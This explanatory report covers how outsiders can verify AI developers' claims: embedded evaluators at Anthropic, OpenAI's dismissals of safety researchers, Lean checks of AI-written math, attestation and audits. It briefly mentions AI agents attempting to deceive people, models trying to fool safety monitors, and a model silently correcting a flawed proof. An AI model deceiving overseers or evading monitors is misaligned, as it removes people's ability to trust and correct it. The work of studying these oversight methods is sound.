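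| First | One narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | Six METR staff |

The METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with those redactions. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it will generally try to share details if they are really necessary for a risk assessment.

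The tiers affect what readers can infer from an evaluator's silence. If METR finished an investigation and published no concerns, that would be fairly good evidence that it had none. SecureBio's silence would be much weaker evidence, because Anthropic might have refused it permission to publish.

Clubic also reports that the METR team works separately from the rest of METR, so even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but the people best placed to notice a mistake in the team's reasoning can't check the evidence.

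In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with the documents and will leave things unreviewed. He is probably right that it can't audit the whole company, but six people put in as much working time in three days as the Hugging Face investigators had altogether, and they can follow a question for months.

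### What outside evaluators asked for

On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The table compares its five conditions with what Anthropic later agreed with METR.

| The forum's condition | Anthropic's terms for METR |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, with no other significant business with the company and no pay that depends on findings | No shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it |
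| Several organisations, covering different risks | METR has full access, while the others are at an early stage |
| Publication of methods, terms and findings, with only time-limited redactions | No veto, and redactions in narrow categories that METR may dispute |
| Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after unflattering findings | Anthropic still chooses its evaluators |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees, except to third parties' data | Roughly equal to its risk teams' access, but without model designs or privileged legal material |

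Anthropic's terms nearly meet the condition on publication. They are weakest on protection, because Anthropic can decline to invite an evaluator back. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, may also have trouble meeting the first condition, because it belongs to Accenture, a large consultancy that may do other business with AI developers.

The signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce, all of which stand to gain work if companies embed more evaluators, though everyone signed in a personal capacity. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR made its own proposals, which called for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

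The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a point that companies' announcements tend to obscure. Readers learn nothing about Claude from a statement that six METR staff have laptops and desks at Anthropic. They need the evaluators to publish what they tested, how they chose the records and what they found. The Hugging Face investigators had only six days and a narrow brief, but they reported the number of transcripts, the source of the data and the known gaps. That gave readers much more information than they would get from an evaluator who had a year's access and reported only that everything looked satisfactory.

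### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In posts quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real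 reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

OpenAI denies this. It says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also claims that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. Zvi observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Since OpenAI has not published its evidence, their reaction is better evidence of OpenAI's reputation than of what happened. The basic facts on which both sides agree don't settle the dispute either, because a person whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR something confidential.

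The dismissals could affect outside estimates whoever is right. Evaluators rely on staff to tell them which logs matter and which tests went badly. If staff now think they could be dismissed for speaking frankly, they will say less, and evaluators will miss some of the bad news. In its letter, the forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation and to allow candid one-on-one conversations with staff, but it doesn't ask them to protect the staff who have those conversations.

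Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. It hadn't done so by 22 October, when METR and Redwood published their test of OpenAI's monitoring, but OpenAI may have agreed to the test before the dismissals.

### Pressure to be gentle and pressure to be alarming

An evaluator that offends a developer may not be invited back. Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other developers from allowing such investigations. These concerns affected their judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the report's emphasis and tone.

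The choice of evaluators can cause bias even if every evaluator is honest. If three equally competent groups differ in how severely they judge the same evidence, and a developer knowingly picks the mildest, that group's verdict will on average be 0.85 standard deviations milder than the average of the three. This happens for the same reason that the best of three test runs overstates a model's ability.

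Funding and press attention may instead push investigators toward alarm. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, for work that includes investigating AI incidents and tracking AI's ability to improve itself. Donors are more likely to fund that work if they think the danger is serious, and journalists are more likely to report an alarming finding than a dull one. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The joint report is much calmer. That may only be the normal difference between the two kinds of writing, but it suggests that an investigator can be gentle about the company while being alarmed about the technology.

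METR's published findings don't lean consistently toward reassurance or alarm. METR said that Anthropic's argument about automated research was inadequate, which an evaluator trying to please the company would hardly have done. It also reported that current models would struggle to fool Anthropic's monitors and that the Hugging Face agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, which an evaluator that wanted to frighten donors would have left out. But outsiders can judge only the findings that METR published, and they can't see how it would have worded them if it had nothing to lose.

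Financial auditors have faced a stronger version of the first pressure, because the companies they check pay them. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, but the companies still pay for their own audits.

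The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

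METR avoids part of the problem because the companies it assesses don't pay it. But OpenAI and Anthropic still choose their evaluators, and usually nobody else can repeat the work. Assigning evaluators at random would be hard while so few groups have the necessary skills. It would be easier to have a second team check a random sample of the transcripts the first team read, or rate the same pieces of Anthropic's research.

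Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners work for the government and can order a bank to fix a problem, whereas METR can only publish. Even this power doesn't always help. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, who had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time.

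## Methods of checking a developer's claim

Anyone can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever produced it, so mathematics is the easiest field in which to check what an unreleased model can do. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by such a model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Outsiders still had to rely on OpenAI's account of how the model had produced them. Claims about safety or research speed require even more trust.

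### What a proof checker confirms

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in small logical steps, and a program called the kernel checks every step. Anyone can download the files and run the check. If the proof passes with no gaps and no extra axioms, the theorem in the file follows from the definitions in the file, no matter who wrote the proof.

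Lean checking only helps with proofs that have a Lean version. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had one in late November. An outside survey, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), labelled 19 of 38 families of results as having a Lean version of the main theorem, but it only recorded which files existed and did not run them.

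OpenAI had warned that some of the other results might contain errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a wrong sign in one also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

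### Whether the formal statement matches the claim

Lean's kernel can't check whether the theorem in the file is the same as the theorem in the paper. For example, one OpenAI manuscript requires a geometric object to be two-dimensional, but *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out that the Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes.

Mismatches like this are fairly common. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 research papers, and four experts judged 473 of the 494 resulting statements faithful to the originals. The other 21 had also passed Lean. People make the same mistake. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 theorems by hand and reviewed the translations, and AI models then found errors in 11 of them.

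The best-known mismatch between a written proof and its Lean version concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced a solution to this $1 million prize problem in September. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two proofs and found that they differ. One bound claimed in the written proof depends on four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result needs five, so it is weaker.

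Lean can accept a model's formal version of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In one simple example, GPT-6 Astra was given a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this proof in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who heard only that "the proof passed" would wrongly think the original argument was sound.

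Bastounis and his co-authors claim that the Lean check doesn't show that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. This matters a lot to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but less to someone estimating the model's ability, because a correct Lean proof of the right theorem means the problem is solved even if the written proof is wrong. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

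People can also disagree about whether the theorem is the right one. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. The proof would solve part of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month while they checked it. When they released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it proves only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the problem excludes. A proof checker can't settle that disagreement, and outsiders couldn't raise the objection until they had seen the formal statement.

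### Failed attempts and human help

OpenAI disclosed that it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. This was better disclosure than in August, when the company published ten results but, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted, didn't say how many problems it had tried without success.

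The 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, or about nine families for every 100 problems. That is only a rough success rate, because one family may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out minor successes.

The number of attempts also changes how much thinking time each result appears to have taken. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. If every attempt took three hours, including the failures, the total was 12,000 hours, or about 32 for each published family. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would also show what kinds of mathematics it can't yet do.

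OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to disclose their prompts and computing, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI released neither the prompts nor the time spent on each problem. Because a prompt can contain much of the idea, Sutherland advises treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until people can use the model themselves.

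Novelty needs a separate check too. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions in existing papers that the person who maintains the problem list didn't know about. Those solutions could have passed Lean as easily as new ones, because Lean checks only whether a proof is correct.

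Endorsements are also easy to misread. Engadget wrote that the advisory group had confirmed the October results, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group had stressed that its involvement did not validate them.

Outside checks can also raise an estimate. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that researchers found the solution to a harder problem inside one of OpenAI's proofs.

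### Proving which model produced a result

A developer could in principle use cryptography to answer Sutherland's objection without releasing the model. The developer first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to those weights without revealing them. For each result, it then computes a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data showing that the committed weights produced a particular answer from a particular prompt. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and it reveals nothing else about the weights.

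Cryptographic proofs of a model's calculations take a long time to produce. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, a pass over 2,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or half a second on a chip that does 10¹⁴ a second. The proof therefore takes about 1,800 times as long as the calculation. At that ratio, proving three hours of a model's thinking would take more than seven months on the same hardware. Better methods may shorten this a good deal, but routine use on the largest models is a long way off.

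Hardware attestation lets an outsider check which code and weights a developer ran, and it adds little computing time. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the code and weights in that area and signs it with a secret key. The outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the one the developer published. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that using a trusted execution environment on Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed most ordinary language-model queries by less than 7%.

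Attestation relies on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody tampering with the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing under $1,000 reads the data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to steal signing keys and forge attestations, including some for Nvidia's system. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. Scher and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that existing chips might not be secure against a well-resourced state.

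An inspector could rerun a random sample of the developer's work. If a developer had faked 5% of its logged results, rerunning 60 results chosen at random would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. But the inspector and the developer would need a data centre they both trusted, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

All three methods can show that a particular model produced a particular answer. They can't show that the tester got the model's best performance, or rule out that the developer ran the test 100 times and submitted one result.

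### Audits at four levels of assurance

Auditors with enough access can look for what the developer left out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column of the table is inferred from their definitions.

| Level | Evidence | Status in January 2026 | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly what the company supplies, mostly about one system | The best current practice | The company withheld or altered something |
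| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a wider look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers | Careful concealment |
| 3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible | Some significant deception |
| 4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible | Honest mistakes by the company or the auditor |

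METR's embedded team at Anthropic looks nearest to level 2. Even a level 4 audit could miss weak elicitation.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true, for example when the company changes the model. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a separate body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

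### Registering tests in advance

Before running a test, a developer could register it by publishing the model's hash, the harness, the computing budget and the number of runs, and by stating which result it will report. The developer could then no longer present the best of ten runs as the only one, and readers would know to ask about a registered test that never produced a score.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared large trials of heart treatments, funded by a US government institute, from before and after 2000, when researchers had to start registering their main outcome in advance. The number of trials reporting a significant benefit fell from 17 of 30 to 2 of 25. Other changes may have contributed, but the drop is so large that selective reporting probably explains a good part of the earlier success.

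Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the report. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly.

An AI developer could also run a test privately and register the test only if it liked the result. Outsiders can prevent this by setting new problems. In the First Proof challenge, mathematicians set ten. OpenAI tried all of them and published its attempts in February 2026, so everyone could see the failures. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI first thought one attempt was probably correct, then reassessed it after experts criticised it.

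### Duties to disclose and protection for whistleblowers

Disclosure laws let developers write their own reports but give them a reason not to lie. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also report their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Grossman's argument that silence implies bad news depends on such a ban, though $1 million is very little for a company with billions in revenue. Developers may redact trade secrets but must, as far as possible, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

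New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models, and must normally have outside evaluators test the model. Most of this information goes to regulators rather than the public. None of these rules clearly obliges a company to prove how much a model speeds up its research.

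Employees can contradict a false report. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the main financial regulator 7%. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for AI too, because staff can provide information about almost any kind of claim.

SB 53 protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who told METR about a hidden test result might have to rely on other laws. The dismissals at OpenAI have made that a practical concern. The absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that a claim is true, because few people may know the facts and many of them own shares in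 the company.

### Listing rival explanations

Analysts who can't get any of this evidence can still try to reason better about what they have. Richards Heuer of the CIA developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses to stop people from merely collecting support for their first idea. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, marks which evidence conflicts with each one, and prefers the one with the least evidence against it.

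Experiments on the analysis of competing hypotheses have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave a probability problem to two groups of intelligence analysts, only one of which had learned and used the method. The trained group was slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, cut the error by 61%. However, a short exercise is very different from months of work on an estimate, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts didn't follow all the steps. Listing rival explanations is still an easy way to decide what evidence to ask for, but there is little reason to trust a conclusion more because someone used the method.

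### Team B

Another approach is to give the same evidence to a second team. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders see the secret evidence behind that year's estimate of Soviet strategic forces and write their own estimates. The best-known panel, Team B, covered Soviet aims and was led by the historian Richard Pipes. Its members already believed the CIA was complacent.

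Team B expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's 1993 account. The panel found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one, much as the Air Force claimed to find missiles in monasteries.

Garthoff concluded that nearly all of the panel's specific criticisms were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the threat. Pipes maintained that the panel was right about the main question, whether Soviet leaders planned to fight and win a nuclear war and not only to deter one. That is harder to check than a count of bombers. The panel pushed estimates of the forces themselves in the wrong direction. A 1989 CIA review found that the agencies' own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had already exaggerated how quickly the Soviets would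 modernise their forces.

Team B is a poor test of second teams in general, because its members all leaned the same way. A third team that expected Soviet weakness would have shown how much the estimate depended on who made it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. This supports choosing people who sincerely disagree, though the experiment didn't measure the accuracy of estimates. For AI, Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the companies being forecast conduct adversarial reviews of influential forecasting models.

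### Checking "our unreleased model doubles research speed"

If a company claims that something has doubled and publishes nothing else, an outsider should first ask what has doubled. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, but the company's August risk report did not conclude that its research was going twice as fast.

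Staff can also be wrong about their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the trial is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about what current models can do.

There are several other explanations for the claim. The company may have bought more computing power or hired more people, or it may be counting only the time spent on coding. To compare them, an analyst can use Bayes' rule:

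new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the claim is true ÷ chance of this result if it is false).

The table shows how each check, applied separately, would change an initial 20% belief in the claim (odds of 1 to 4). All the inputs are invented.

| Check | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces new machine-checked proofs | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
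| Attestation shows that the model did the logged work | 95% | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| Level 1 audit | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Level 2 audit | 85% | 30% | 41% | 5% |
| Registered trial run by outsiders | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| The company repeats the claim in a report with penalties for lying | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| No employee contradicts it | 97% | 85% | 22% | 5% |
| A second team agrees, using the same public evidence | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |

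Proof checking requires the least trust in the developer, but it is almost no help in checking a claim that a model has doubled the speed of a company's research, because a model can be excellent at mathematics without speeding up research that much. Attestation also helps little, because it can confirm which model did the work but not how long the work would have taken without that model.

The registered trial helps most because it measures that difference. Outsiders would choose a set of research tasks, assign each at random to staff with or without the model, and record the time taken. Even then, faster tasks need not mean equally faster research. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for experiments to run, and the model makes the other half three times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

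1 / (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 1.5.

An auditor with access to project records could find out how much of the time is spent waiting. If the trial and a level 2 audit both supported the claim, and their errors were independent, confidence in the claim would rise to about 85%. If both relied on the same company log, and it left out abandoned projects, both could easily be wrong for the same reason.
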